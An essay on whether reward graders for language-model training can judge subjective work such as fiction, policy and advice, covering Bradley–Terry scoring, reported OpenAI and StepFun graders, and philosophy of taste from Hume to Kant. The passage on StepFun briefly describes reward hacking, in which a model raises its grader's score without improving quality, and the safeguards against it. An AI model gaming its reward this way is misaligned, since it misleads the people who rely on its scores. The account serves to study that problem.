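# Can a universal verifier grade subjective work? Novels, public policies and career advice as targets of a reward signal

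## What a verifier is, and what would make one universal

In machine learning, a verifier is a procedure that takes a task and an answer and returns a grade meant to track whether the answer is correct or good. The simplest verifiers are ordinary programs that compare a number with an answer key or run code against a set of tests. AI laboratories use such grades to train language models, and the models have improved fastest in mathematics and programming, where a program can do the checking. Much of what people ask of these models, such as novels, public policies and career advice, can be good or bad but has no answer key for a program to use. In the summer of 2025, the technology press reported that OpenAI was working with a "universal verifier", a grader that would rate answers even in fields like these.

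In practice, "verifier" usually means a neural network that stands in for the true check, as the essay *Rethinking verifiability* points out. For example, a network that predicts whether a mathematician would accept a proof can be wrong about sound proofs. The ground truth is whatever makes a grade correct independently of the grader that issued it. "Grader" is a more neutral word for anything that returns a score for use in training, whether or not there is a ground truth for that score.

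### Training a model on grades

Laboratories use graders in reinforcement learning. Alexander Wei of OpenAI, interviewed in Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans* (2025), described this method as rewarding good behaviour and penalising bad behaviour until the good becomes more likely. Each round of training a language model goes roughly as follows. The model receives a prompt, such as a request for a short story about a lighthouse keeper, and writes several answers, which differ because it draws each word at random from the likely continuations. A grader scores every answer. The training program then adjusts the model's internal weights to make the high-scoring answers a little more probable and the low-scoring ones a little less. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes the procedure used by the Chinese company StepFun, which draws 16 answers to each of 256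 reasoning prompts per round, and 8 answers to each of 512 prompts where the aim is to please human readers.

This kind of training has become a large part of the business. Scale AI, which supplies training data to laboratories, says more than half of its training work now involves reinforcement learning, up from probably less than a quarter six months earlier (Kantrowitz, 2026, *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*). The figure is the company's own, though it fits the direction of the field.

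The training loop works the same way wherever the score comes from. A verifiable reward comes from checking the answer against a key, a test suite or a formal rule. A reward model is a neural network trained on comparisons. People (or other AI systems) pick the better of two answers to the same prompt, and the network learns to predict their picks. An LLM judge is a language model that reads the answer and grades it, often after writing out some reasoning, and sometimes using a rubric, a weighted list of criteria. These categories overlap. On science and engineering questions that have right answers, StepFun's engineers found that a model-based verifier gave results 2.0% better on average than a rule-based mathematics checker, over 450 training steps on an internal model. Neural models are thus already used where an answer key exists, presumably because a correct answer can be written in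 many ways and a rigid rule misses some of them.

Most reward models rest on a formula named after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. It assigns each answer a score r and turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

P(a beats b) = sigmoid(r(a) − r(b)), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Suppose the network gives one opening paragraph a score of 1.2 and another a score of 0.2. The difference is 1, and the sigmoid of 1 is about 0.73, so the first paragraph is predicted to win 73% of comparisons. A difference of 2 would give 88%. Scores of 101.2 and 100.2 would also give 73%, so the zero point of the scale is arbitrary. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices people made as probable as possible.

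The formula also doesn't show why the figure is 73% and not 100%. Every reader might waver between the two paragraphs and lean slightly toward the first, or 73 readers in a hundred might firmly prefer the first while 27 just as firmly prefer the second. Disagreement of this sort about sums is mostly error, which averaging removes, but disagreement about fiction may be a real division of taste, and the fitted score averages that away too.

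A second formula governs how scores become changes to the model. In one widely used recipe, the training program compares each answer only with the other answers to the same prompt, by computing a group-normalised advantage:

advantage = (r − mean) / std

Here the mean and the standard deviation (std) come from the group of answers to that prompt. If four stories about the lighthouse keeper score 6, 7, 7 and 8, the mean is 7 and the standard deviation is about 0.71, so the advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41. The program makes the last story more probable and the first less probable, and the middle two have no effect. A harsher grader who gave 3, 4, 4 and 5 would produce the same advantages, and so would one who spread the scores more widely and gave 4, 7, 7 and 10. If all four stories got the same score, the program would learn nothing from them.

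Only differences between answers to the same prompt matter, then, and this has consequences for grading subjective work. On the one hand it lowers the bar. A grader useful for training need not know whether a good sonnet is worth more than a good tax reform, since it will never meet the two in one group. On the other hand, dividing by the standard deviation magnifies small differences. If the four stories score 7.0, 7.0, 7.0 and 7.1, the last gets an advantage of +1.73, larger than the story that stood a full point above the average in the earlier example. A tenth of a point may be nothing more than the grader's noise, and the model will be pushed towards it anyway. (StepFun uses another baseline. Its training program relies on a second network, a critic, to estimate how well an answer is likely to do, and works from the gap between that estimate and the actual score.)

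### Why checking is often easier than producing

The approach relies on a grader that can recognise good answers the trained model cannot yet reliably produce. This is plausible because checking an answer is often easier than producing one. AI researcher Jason Wei gives everyday examples in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. A sudoku takes much longer to solve than to check. A team of engineers needs years to write the code behind Instagram, but any layperson can quickly see whether the site works. Wei generalises from these examples to what he calls verifier's law: the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train an AI system to do it, and AI will eventually solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify.

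Wei lists five properties that make a task verifiable in this sense: everyone agrees on what a good solution is, checking a solution takes seconds, many solutions can be checked at once, the check correlates tightly with real quality, and solutions can be ranked by how good they are instead of just passing or failing. He adds that people can make a task easier to verify by doing work in advance, such as writing an answer key for a competition problem or good tests for a program.

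For a novel, an LLM judge easily meets three of the criteria on this list. It can read a manuscript quickly, read thousands in parallel and rank them by scoring each on any scale. But using an LLM judge doesn't ensure agreement about what is good, or a tight link between the score and the quality. For a mathematics problem, the answer key supplies both. It is unclear what work in advance would do the same for a novel, though the obvious candidates are a rubric or a large collection of critics' verdicts.

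Public policy and career advice are also hard to verify because, as Wei notes, some proposals take far longer to check than to make. His example is a diet of only bison and broccoli, which anyone can suggest in a sentence but which would take years to test on a general population. Advice to leave a safe job for a start-up is just as quick to write, but it may take a decade to learn how it turned out, and no one can see how the other choice would have gone.

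The AI safety researcher John Wentworth doubts the asymmetry more generally. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, he contrasts his view with one he attributes to his fellow researcher Paul Christiano, that solutions to problems are generally easy to verify. (The attribution is Wentworth's guess, and at least one reader disputed it.) Wentworth expects that close study of almost anything in his house, such as the keyboard, chair or refrigerator, would reveal a flaw that makes his life worse and that he never noticed when buying it. A chair can feel fine in the shop and leave its owner with a sore neck for years. Buyers check what is easy to check, so makers have little reason to improve the rest.

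One commenter on the essay put this doubt in mathematical terms. People who think that checking is easier than solving often have in mind what computer scientists call NP problems, which are roughly those whose solutions a computer can check quickly. The intuition is sound for these problems, but there it means only that checking is easier than solving when checking is easy. Choosing the refrigerator that best serves one's long-term values is not an NP problem, because nobody can write down the test that the right refrigerator would pass. Another commenter objected that this isn't a hard problem in the computer scientist's sense, because no one has stated it precisely enough. That objection is, if anything, more serious for a grader of novels, since more computing power might solve a hard problem, but someone would first have to state this one precisely.

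Wentworth's critics fairly reply that the claim was only comparative. It is easier to find out whether a chair is comfortable than to build one, and people routinely benefit from goods they could not make and cannot fully assess. Likewise, many readers who could never write a good story can tell a good one from a dull one. For training, though, the comparative claim is not quite enough. The grader has to rank several answers by the same model correctly, and as the model improves, its answers become closer in quality and harder to rank. A reader who can reliably tell a competent story from a clumsy one may be close to guessing between two competent ones, and normalisation then turns small differences in score into large training updates.

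Not everyone expects the boundary to last. Cunningham (2025), in *LLM verification*, predicts that documents will soon come with a checklist of properties that language models have verified, as mathematicians already check proofs with the formal language Lean and programmers check code with tests. His sample checklist covers whether the factual claims are accurate, the argument is consistent, the central idea is new, and the writing is readable. A fact-checker could settle the first by looking things up, but readability depends on the reader, and the checklist doesn't separate these two kinds of property.

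### The "universal verifier" at OpenAI

The idea that a laboratory might already have crossed this boundary dates from the International Mathematical Olympiad of July 2025. An experimental OpenAI model worked on the six problems under the contestants' time limits, without tools or internet access, and solved five of them, scoring 35 out of 42, the gold-medal threshold. It was not an official entrant, and OpenAI hired former medallists to mark the proofs. People who train models were more interested in how the team explained the score than in the score itself. An Olympiad answer is a proof of several pages in ordinary language, with no single number to compare with a key.

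In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, Alexander Wei said that the team was encouraged early on by progress on "hard-to-verify tasks", whereas earlier reinforcement learning had focused on verifiable rewards. His colleague Noam Brown said that the techniques were general-purpose and that OpenAI was using them, or planned to use them, in other systems. The team had also decided against Lean for the sake of generality, because informal reasoning can address many more problems than a formal language can express. The third member, Sheryl Hsu, came closest to describing a grader when she told Scientific American that the project had involved "being able to grade outputs that aren't single answers". She said that this was not in GPT-5 and that she hoped to see it in later models. None of the three explained how the grading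 worked.

The phrase "universal verifier" reached the public that summer through two articles in The Information, a subscription news site. They were *Inside OpenAI’s Rocky Path to GPT-5*, by Stephanie Palazzolo, Erin Woo and Amir Efrati, and *Why ‘Universal Verifiers’ Are OpenAI’s Secret Weapon*, by Palazzolo and Rocket Drew. According to the summary in The Decoder's *OpenAI prepares to launch GPT-5, but big leaps are unlikely*, OpenAI was increasingly relying on a universal verifier that automatically rates the quality of a model's responses, even for subjective tasks such as creative writing, and had used it in the Olympiad model. The summary also reports that the OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek suggested this reinforcement learning system could become the basis of artificial general intelligence (AGI). Other accounts of the reporting described a language model that looks things up and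 then checks and grades another model's answers. If that is right, the universal verifier was an LLM judge with research tools and a lot of computing power.

The interviews support only part of the press reports. The team claimed general techniques and progress on tasks that are hard to verify. The press reports added that there is one system, that it grades creative writing and that it trained the Olympiad model. OpenAI's formal documents do not settle whether those additions are true. The report that accompanied *GPT-5* says in its sentence on training that the company's reasoning models learn to reason through reinforcement learning, and the corresponding sentence for *GPT-5.4 Thinking* is nearly identical. Neither sentence mentions a grader. Tworek has since left the company. According to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI researcher says current AI models can't learn from mistakes*, he now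 says he would not speak of AGI until models can get themselves unstuck on a problem.

Even if the press reports were accurate in every detail, the Olympiad would be weak evidence about novels, because "hard to verify" covers two different difficulties. No simple program can mark a proof written in ordinary language, but competent mathematicians who read it carefully will agree on whether it is correct. Here, three former medallists marked each proof and were unanimous on every one. A poem is hard to verify because competent readers can understand it perfectly and still disagree about whether it is any good. Alexander Wei drew this distinction when he told Scientific American why his team had chosen mathematics. He said that consensus is easier to reach on a proof, and that with poetry "you'll have more disagreement among readers". The Olympiad result suggests that training can succeed where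 no program can do the marking, but leaves open whether it can succeed where the markers disagree.

OpenAI has since trained for qualities that look more like the second kind. In June 2026, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models*, OpenAI researchers used reinforcement learning on realistic conversations to strengthen traits such as truthfulness, fairness and concern for human well-being, and the model improved on 44 of 53 independent benchmarks. Concern for human well-being has no answer key, so some grader must have exercised judgment, but The Decoder's article doesn't identify the grader.

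### A published example

StepFun has been more open, and *Step 3.5 Flash* describes how it grades open-ended work. The company sorts tasks by the kind of supervision they allow. Rule-based checkers grade code, logic and instruction following, and model-based verifiers grade science questions. For search tasks, a language model scores whether the answer names the right entities. Tasks without a checkable answer go to what the company calls a generative reward model, a reasoning model that compares each response with one fixed reference answer and returns its confidence that the response is better. The training program converts this confidence into a Bradley–Terry win rate against the reference and uses it as the reward.

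StepFun grades research reports separately, using an LLM judge that marks each rubric item as satisfied, partly satisfied or unsatisfied. Its engineers found that the middle mark often didn't match experts' preferences, so they reduced the three marks to two before using them as rewards.

Several of the other details guard against reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without raising the quality the score is meant to measure. In September 2026, Scale Labs, the research arm of Scale AI, described how the training judge's scores keep rising while true quality falls. The reward model lowers its confidence for long answers, to stop responses from growing without limit during training. Fabricated citations, overconfident claims and mixed languages reduce the reward to zero, regardless of the comparison's result. While the reward model is itself being trained, another model monitors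 it and cuts its reward when it picks the right answer for bad reasons. The company credits this monitoring with gains of 0.5% to 3% on every benchmark over 200 training steps.

StepFun's reported gains come from its own tests on an internal model. They show that the graders help on benchmarks, but not that the preference grader judges prose correctly. The system is a collection of graders, with an initial sorting step to select which one applies.

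### Three meanings of "universal"

The word "universal" can make three claims about grading.

A universal method is a single way of building graders that can be applied in every domain. One candidate is to collect comparisons, fit Bradley–Terry scores and train a grader on the result, which can be done for anything that people can compare in pairs. The graders for different domains could have nothing in common except how they were made. The method would fail in any domain where the comparisons carry no information about what is good. Career advice may be such a domain if the people comparing two pieces of advice have no idea how either would turn out. Brown is making a claim about a universal method when he calls his team's techniques general-purpose.

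A universal grader is one trained system that grades accurately in every domain by that domain's own standard. It would grade a sonnet by the standard for sonnets and a pension reform by the standard for pension reforms. The press reports about OpenAI describe something like this, or an ambition to build it. The claim that such a grader exists is much stronger than the one about method, because a single domain in which the system grades badly is enough to refute it. It also requires each domain to have a standard against which grades can be accurate.

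A universal standard is one measure of goodness that ranks answers in every domain and is valid for every judge. Saying that one exists is a claim about value, which a laboratory could not establish by training better models. Group normalisation uses only the differences between answers to the same prompt, so a grader could work perfectly in every domain even if its 7 for a novel and its 7 for a pension reform were not comparable. A universal standard might also exist without any machine being able to apply it. Nobody on the Olympiad team claimed to have found one. The risk is that a system that scores every answer will seem to have one built in, because scores on the same scale look comparable even when they are not.

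## Ground truth: what could make a grade correct

A universal grader would have to be accurate in every domain, and a grade can only be accurate if something makes it so. Many people doubt that anything does this for a novel or a piece of career advice. Their doubt amounts to a short argument:

1. A verifier needs a fact, independent of its own verdict, that makes the verdict right or wrong.
2. Subjective tasks have no such fact.
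3. So subjective tasks have no verifier.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and premise 1 is hard to reject. Suppose a grader gives a story 7 on Monday and 5 on Tuesday. If nothing outside the grader determines how good the story is, neither score is a mistake, so better training has no error to correct. Whether the argument is sound therefore depends on premise 2.

The psychologist Adam Mastroianni defended a view of this kind in 2026, in Experimental History's *Infinite midwit*. He uses "objective intelligence" to mean the ability to solve problems with clear boundaries and checkable solutions, such as finding the cube root of 38,126. Subjective intelligence handles vague problems, such as how to live a good life. He claims that only objective intelligence can be trained and validated. His main evidence is the prose of language models, which is grammatical but which he finds lifeless.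 He can't say what would fix it, and he argues that "you can't minimize what you can't measure".

Some of Mastroianni's evidence points the other way. He remarks on the agreement about AI prose among Jasmine Sun, Erik Hoel and Sam Kriss, three very different writers who have all recently concluded that language models write badly. If such different readers agree, there is something to check a grader against. Readers who can't explain why one paragraph is better than another can still pick the better one, and the Bradley–Terry formula turns enough of these picks into a score. Mastroianni could reply that the score would record only what readers happen to pick, and that people who agree about bad prose may not agree on how to rank good prose. Both objections are fair, but they concern which fact the score tracks and how far the agreement extends, while Premise 2 is the much stronger claim that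 there is no fact to track.

### Four senses of "subjective"

A headache is subjective because it is someone's experience, but whether the person has one is still a fact, and a doctor who thinks the patient is faking may be wrong. Part of what people want from career advice is subjective in the same way. If an accountant retrained as a nurse, whether she is happier now is a fact about her, though nobody else can observe it directly.

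Even if Mastroianni is right that a computer can read about experiences but never have them, a grader might not need to have them. A doctor who has never had a migraine can still learn to predict which drug will relieve one.

People also call a question subjective when they disagree about it, even if it has a correct answer. Economists disagree, for example, about whether a minimum wage has raised unemployment in a particular city, but that question has a correct answer. A property can also be called subjective because it depends on how people respond, as being funny seems to depend on what makes people laugh. Sometimes "subjective" means that there is no fact of the matter.

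Premise 2 requires the last of these meanings, but most of its appeal comes from the others. A sceptic who starts from the others still has to show that a question about experience or taste has no answer that a grader could get wrong. The most promising evidence for this is a disagreement in which neither side seems to have made a mistake.

### Disagreement without error

*Faultless Disagreement* (Kölbel 2004) defines a faultless disagreement as one in which one thinker believes a proposition, another believes its negation, and neither has made a mistake. In the paper's example, Olivia thinks Matisse is better than Picasso and Felicity thinks the opposite. Both have seen plenty of each artist's work and given the question enough thought. Each may have the view she ought to have, so that either would go wrong by switching. If so, a grader that ranked the two painters could not correct either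 woman.

Kölbel doesn't claim that all disagreements about taste are faultless. If a man thinks Grace Kelly was prettier than Mai Zetterling because he has forgotten what Zetterling looked like, he has made an ordinary error that can be corrected with a photograph. A critic who judges a novel after skimming its second half makes the same kind of error. So even if grades ultimately depend on taste, a grader can still catch some mistakes.

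There is a short proof, though, that faultless disagreement is impossible. If Matisse is better, Felicity believes something untrue, and if he isn't, Olivia does. Believing something untrue is a mistake, so one of them is mistaken either way. The proof uses no facts about painting and works just as well for whether sardines are tasty. Crispin Wright, in *Alethic pluralism, deflationism and faultless disagreement* (2021), asks whether the idea of faultless disagreement makes sense, though he thinks it is entrenched in how people ordinarily regard food, comedy and art.

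Realists accept the proof and say that one of the two women is wrong, even if nobody can ever find out which. On this view there is a fact about the painters, so premise 2 is false, but the fact is of little use to anyone building a grader. Kölbel objects that this blunt realism ignores an obvious difference. People who disagree about how many others are in the room assume that somebody has miscounted, but people who disagree about sardines don't assume that anyone is wrong. But Schafer (2011), in *Faultless Disagreement and Aesthetic Realism*, argues that realism is compatible with the kind of faultless disagreement found in matters of taste.

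Contextualists avoid the proof by saying that each woman is describing her own taste. Olivia means that she prefers Matisse, Felicity means that she doesn't, and both are right. This would suit the builder of a grader, because Olivia's preferences are facts and anyone can ask her about them. But it also means that the two women don't disagree. MacFarlane (2006) points out in *Relativism and Disagreement* that if "apples are delicious" just means that they taste good to the speaker, two people who argue about apples contradict each other no more than a man who says "My name is John" contradicts one who says "My name is not John".

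Kölbel also describes someone who prefers Matisse on Monday and believes he is the better painter. She then looks harder at the paintings, and by Wednesday she thinks that belief was false. She still preferred him on Monday, so "better" and "preferred by me" must mean different things. This matters for any grader that learns from users' choices, because users may later regard some of those choices as mistakes.

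Kölbel and MacFarlane both conclude that truth about such matters is relative. Olivia and Felicity disagree about a single proposition, which is true from one perspective and false from the other, and a person is mistaken only if she believes something untrue from her own perspective. On MacFarlane's version, whoever assesses a claim supplies the standard of taste. Each one's claim is accurate by her own taste and inaccurate by the other's. No standard makes both claims accurate, which is why they really do disagree. MacFarlane suggests that such arguments have a social use, because the discomfort of controversy nudges people towards sharing tastes and senses of humour.

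If the relativists are right, a grade for a novel is accurate or inaccurate once someone has said whose taste counts. A grader that gives the novel 8 without naming a kind of reader leaves part of its claim unstated. This counts against a universal standard, which would have to be valid for every judge, but a universal grader could still work by applying Olivia's standard for Olivia and Felicity's for Felicity. A sceptic could still defend premise 2 with expressivism, a rival of moral realism that in its simplest form treats "Matisse is better" as the expression of an attitude that is neither true nor false. But it would still be a fact that Olivia has the attitude, and a grader could be wrong about that.

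### Goodness as a matter of response

A property is response-dependent if it consists in how suitable people would respond to a thing under suitable conditions. Colour is the usual example. On one account, a tomato is red because it would look red to people with normal sight in daylight. Someone who sees it under a street lamp and calls it brown is wrong, even though being red depends on how things look to people. A camera can sort red tomatoes from green ones without visual experience.

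Smith, Lewis and Johnston (1989), in *Dispositional Theories of Value*, debated whether goodness might work in a similar way, though Michael Smith warned against resting the case on a tight analogy with colour. David Lewis's contribution, reprinted as *Dispositional theories of value* (1999), defines values as exactly the things we would tend to value under ideal conditions. Lewis calls this theory subjective because it analyses value in terms of people's attitudes, but he denies that it makes whatever people think about value true or that it leaves no truth about value.

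If Lewis is right, premise 2 rests on a confusion about independence. Premise 1 requires a fact independent of the grader's verdict. How attentive readers would respond to a story depends on their minds, but not on the grader. If the grader gives an overwrought story a 9 and those readers would tire of it by the third page, the grade is wrong.

If people learned what good prose is from texts written to please a grader, their responses would drift towards its scores and no longer be much of an independent check on it. Lewis had a related worry about his theory. It doesn't quite imply that different things would have been values if people had been disposed differently, but in his words "it comes too close for comfort".

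The definition also leaves open who "we" are and which conditions are ideal. Suppose fans adore a romance novel that reviewers dismiss and most people would never open. Applying Lewis's formula to this book requires first picking the group. For works of art, David Hume chose a small class of practised "true judges". For advice, some philosophers appeal to an ideal adviser, roughly a fully informed version of the person asking. Lewis called his position "subjectivism with bells and whistles", which Nolan (2021), in *What Would Lewis Do?*, takes to mean, broadly, that what a person correctly calls good depends on that person's attitudes.

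The choice of group would matter less if everyone responded alike under ideal conditions. But they might not, which Egan (2012) describes in *Relativist Dispositional Theories of Value* as a recurring problem for dispositional theories. More information and more careful reading might bring the fans and the reviewers together, or just make each side surer of its view. Smith also notes that someone can accept a dispositional account of what value judgements mean and still hold that none of them is true. That could be the case if nothing would draw the required response from all the suitable people. Premise 2 would then be right about some domains, but only because of how people happen to respond in them.

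### Five candidates

Anyone building a grader has to choose a ground truth that is available in practice. The simplest is an answer key, which covers parts of many subjective tasks. It can show whether a policy paper quotes the right unemployment figure, but not whether the proposal is worth its cost. A later outcome would show whether unemployment fell, or whether an accountant who was advised to become a nurse was still glad of the change five years later. But outcomes arrive late, and they don't show what would have happened without the policy or the advice.

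Expert verdicts come sooner, but experts disagree, and someone has to decide who counts as one. The user's own verdict is the easiest to collect. On a contextualist account of taste, it is very nearly the relevant fact, although Kölbel's example shows that people can disown their earlier verdicts. An idealised judge, who has all the relevant information and makes no mistakes, has the best claim to be right, but no such judge is available to consult.

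These candidates differ in whether they make a grade correct or only give evidence that it is. If several doctors say that a bone is broken, an X-ray can show that they are all wrong, so their agreement is only evidence. If many attentive readers love a novel, it's hard to think of anything that could overrule them, except perhaps better readers. For a response-dependent property, the verdicts of suitable people come much closer to making a grade correct. Economists' verdicts on a reform involve both kinds of judgment. Events can prove their forecasts wrong, but can't settle on their own whether lower unemployment was worth higher prices.

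### Reliability and validity in school writing

Schools have long graded writing without an answer key, and their assessment specialists distinguish reliability, which is agreement between repeated gradings, from validity, which is whether the grade measures what it is meant to measure. *The black box of AI assessment* (Christodoulou and Wheadon, 2026) gives the example of a ten-word spelling test. Different markers would give it the same score, so it is reliable, but it would be a poor measure of how well a child writes. An AI judge that simply preferred the longer essay would be equally reliable, and it would also be a poor measure of writing quality.

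The company No More Marking sells comparative judgement to schools. In this method, markers compare two pieces of writing at a time and pick the better one instead of giving marks, and a statistical model turns the picks into a scale. The company reports that on children's creative writing, two human judges pick the same script about 85% of the time. It says its AI judges agree with the human judges about 82–83% of the time, and agree with one another more than humans do.

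The company has a commercial interest in these figures, but it offers other evidence. When it split schools between human and AI judges, pupils' results correlated about as strongly between sessions in both groups. The AI judges' scores for Australian pupils in Years 2 to 6 also followed the pattern found in earlier research, in which writing improves quickly at first and then more slowly. Christodoulou reviews the largest disagreements between human and AI judges and finds that most come from the humans pressing the wrong button or being misled by bad handwriting.

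Like the 73% in the Bradley–Terry example, an agreement rate of 85% can't show by itself whether people are making errors or differ in taste. Suppose every pair has a better script and each marker independently finds it 92% of the time. Two markers agree when both are right or both are wrong:

0.92² + 0.08² ≈ 0.85

They would agree just as often if there were no better script and 92 markers in 100 had a settled preference for the same one. Showing the same marker the same pair a month later would help to separate the two cases. Markers who were making random errors would sometimes switch, and markers with a settled taste would not. (A marker with a settled prejudice wouldn't switch either, so even this test is imperfect.)

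The agreement rate also depends on how much the scripts differ in quality. Two children of the same age may write at very different levels, and most adults will spot the stronger writer. Agreement is likely to be lower on a trained model's answers to a single prompt, because they are closer in quality.

Whether agreement with human judges counts as validity depends on what the grade is supposed to measure. Christodoulou wants human judgement in marking because she thinks pupils should learn to write in ways that other people appreciate. If schools accept this response-dependent standard, a human judge's pick is direct evidence of the quality they care about. A school that mainly wanted its pupils to argue soundly would need other evidence, because readers can appreciate a bad argument. Validity can also decline with use. Christodoulou and Wheadon point out that if an AI judge rewarded long-windedness,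 teachers would eventually teach pupils to be long-winded.

### When the answer key is a preference

Zhang, Ding and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu have tried to give open-ended tasks an answer key. *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation* (2025) applies reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) to existing datasets in which each prompt comes with one response that an annotator chose and one that the annotator rejected. The team puts the two responses in random order, labels them A and B, and asks the model being trained which is better. A simple program gives a reward of 1 if the model's letter matches the annotator's choice and 0 otherwise. The team used about 20,000 prompts with their response pairs, leaving out questions that the model already answered too easily.

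This training teaches a model to judge responses, and the hope is that it will also write better ones. In early runs the model's own responses became very short. Zhang and colleagues therefore added a second term to the training objective, in which an ordinary reward model scores what the trained model writes on a small set of prompts:

objective = average multiple-choice reward + 0.1 × average reward-model score

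Averaged over seven benchmarks, a reasoning model with 14 billion parameters scored 40.76 with the method and 37.47 when trained on reward-model scores alone, a gain of 3.29 points. The gain was 1.75 points when both methods used the same prompts, 2.30 for a smaller reasoning model and only 0.50 for a model not trained to reason. The preference data alone doesn't seem to explain the improvement. Training the 14-billion-parameter model directly to make the chosen responses more likely and the rejected ones less likely raised its score only from 32.66 to 33.77.

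So the method may well be useful, but "verifiable" describes only one step of it. The program establishes beyond dispute whether the model picked the same response as the annotator, but not whether that response was better. If Olivia had done the labelling, the answer in the key would be Matisse, and if Felicity had done it, Picasso. The program would apply either key equally strictly. If someone swapped the labels on all 20,000 pairs, the check would be just as reliable, but the model would learn to prefer the worse responses.

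Zhang and colleagues claim only that correctness is well defined within the multiple-choice question, even where the original prompt has no unambiguous ground truth. That is true, but a sceptic can still ask what made the annotator's choice correct. If goodness is response-dependent, that choice is evidence of it, because it records one person's response on one occasion. The strength of that evidence depends on who the person was, how carefully they read and whether they would choose the same way again, and the program checks none of this.

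The key also covers only responses that someone has compared. It can be used to mark the model's choice between two existing stories but not a story the model has just written, so that part of the training needed the reward model again. The evidence that the writing improved has a similar gap. Two of the seven benchmarks test whether a model follows instructions. The other five score open-ended answers, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that evaluating such answers depends heavily on LLM judges, whose own grades need a ground truth.

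## Grading fiction: can the judgment of good critics serve as a standard?

If the verdict of good critics can make a grade correct, a grader of fiction has a standard to meet even without an answer key. It should assess literary quality, which is roughly how rewarding a text is to people who read it attentively and for its own sake.

Several other properties are easier to measure than quality and are easily mistaken for it. Correctness covers spelling, grammar, consistent facts and obedience to the prompt, but a story with no errors can still be dull. Fluency, or how smoothly the sentences run, is not a reliable sign of quality either, since language models have plenty of it and *Finnegans Wake* has very little. Sales depend on price, advertising and luck as well as on the book, and Herman Melville's *Moby-Dick* sold only a few thousand copies in his lifetime.

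Popularity seems a more direct measure of quality if quality depends on how readers respond, but it also reflects how readers influence one another. Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts measured this kind of influence among music listeners in the Music Lab experiment, published in 2006 as *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*. More than 14,000 visitors to a website could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download any they liked. Some visitors saw only the names of the songs and bands. The others entered one of eight separate "worlds", where they also saw how often earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song. Every world started with the same songs and no downloads, so if only the music mattered, the eight charts should have been similar.

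The charts came out very differently. The song "Lockdown", by the band 52metro, ranked 26th among visitors who chose independently, but first in one world and 40th in another. When the site listed the songs in order of downloads, the hits became bigger and harder to predict. The songs that independent visitors liked best rarely did badly, and the ones they liked least rarely did well, but the rest could finish almost anywhere. Popularity therefore carries some information about quality, mostly at the extremes. A grader used in training has to rank answers of similar quality, which is where the charts were least informative.

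### Hume's true judges

The independent visitors had no one to copy, but they weren't necessarily good listeners. David Hume's essay *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757) is about whose responses should count. Hume grants that a feeling can't be false the way a belief can, but he observes that nobody takes seriously a person who ranks the minor poet John Ogilby as Milton's equal.

Hume's standard is the joint verdict of "true judges", who have five traits. They have good sense, which lets them see what a work is meant to do and whether its parts serve that purpose. They have delicacy, the ability to notice small ingredients in a complex effect. They have practice, which includes reading the same work more than once. They have compared many works of different merit. And they are free from prejudice, so they can ignore any friendship with the author and read as the intended audience would.

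Hume illustrates delicacy with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two of Sancho Panza's kinsmen taste wine from a cask. Both say it is good, but one notices a hint of leather and the other a hint of iron. Everyone laughs at them until someone empties the cask and finds an old key on a leather strap.

In Hume's story of the wine tasters, the key found at the bottom of the barrel is independent evidence of who was right. The builder of a grader would like to have such evidence, but a novel provides none. The nearest thing Hume offers is the test of time. Homer pleased readers in Athens and Rome, and still pleased them in Paris and London two thousand years later. Fashion or powerful friends can keep a bad book popular for a while, but not through so many changes of government, religion and language.

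The test of time is far too slow for a story that a model has just written, so the judges have to predict its result, and they can get it wrong. Hume himself thought it obvious that Joseph Addison was a much better writer than John Bunyan, but many later critics would rank Bunyan higher. The test also isn't fully independent of the critics. Publishers reprint and schools assign the books that earlier critics praised, so a classic may owe part of its standing to the same process that took "Lockdown" to the top of one chart.

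An old objection to Hume's definition is that it is circular, because it defines good books as the ones true judges admire and true judges as the people who admire good books. Peter Kivy replied in *Hume's Standard of Taste: Breaking the Circle* (1967) that we can recognise some of a true judge's traits without knowing which books are good, because people also show good sense, delicacy and freedom from prejudice outside the arts. The circularity is harder to avoid for practice and comparison, since years of reading only bad novels might not train anyone's taste. But we can at least check how widely someone has read without deciding which of the books were good.

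Hume concedes that true judges will sometimes disagree without any of them being at fault, because they differ in temperament and come from different periods and countries. In his view, a reader may prefer Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty without being wrong at any age. His standard can therefore place Milton above Ogilby but can't rank Ovid against Tacitus. A grader built on Bradley–Terry scores will rank them anyway, because it has to put every pair in some order, but the judges have no joint verdict that would make the ranking correct.

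In *Hume's Standard of Taste: The Real Problem* (2002), Jerrold Levinson says he thinks the circle is a lesser difficulty than explaining why someone who isn't a true judge should care what true judges enjoy. A reader who is happy with thrillers may agree that critics prefer Proust and see no reason to change. Levinson answers that people who can fully appreciate the masterpieces that have passed the test of time have shown that they can tell which works offer the most rewarding experiences. Their enthusiasm for another book is therefore evidence that it has more to offer than what the reader usually reads. John Stuart Mill argued similarly that the better of two pleasures is the one preferred by people who know both.

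This gives the thriller reader a reason to try Proust, though perhaps not a strong enough one. Learning to enjoy Proust takes time that the reader could spend on thrillers, and some readers will never enjoy him. Levinson himself later worried, in *Artistic Worth and Personal Taste* (2010), about what would happen to personal taste if everyone aimed to like what ideal critics like. The same problem arises for a commercial grader, because a model trained on the verdicts of true judges might write better novels that most of its customers don't want to read.

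### Kant: agreement without proof

Immanuel Kant rejected the idea that a panel's verdict could settle whether a work is beautiful. In the *Critique of the Power of Judgment* (1790), he distinguishes the agreeable from the beautiful. Someone who calls a wine agreeable should be content to add "to me", but someone who calls a poem beautiful demands that everyone else agree, even though her judgment rests on a feeling of pleasure and not on a concept. She isn't predicting that they will agree, so a survey showing that they don't would not refute her.

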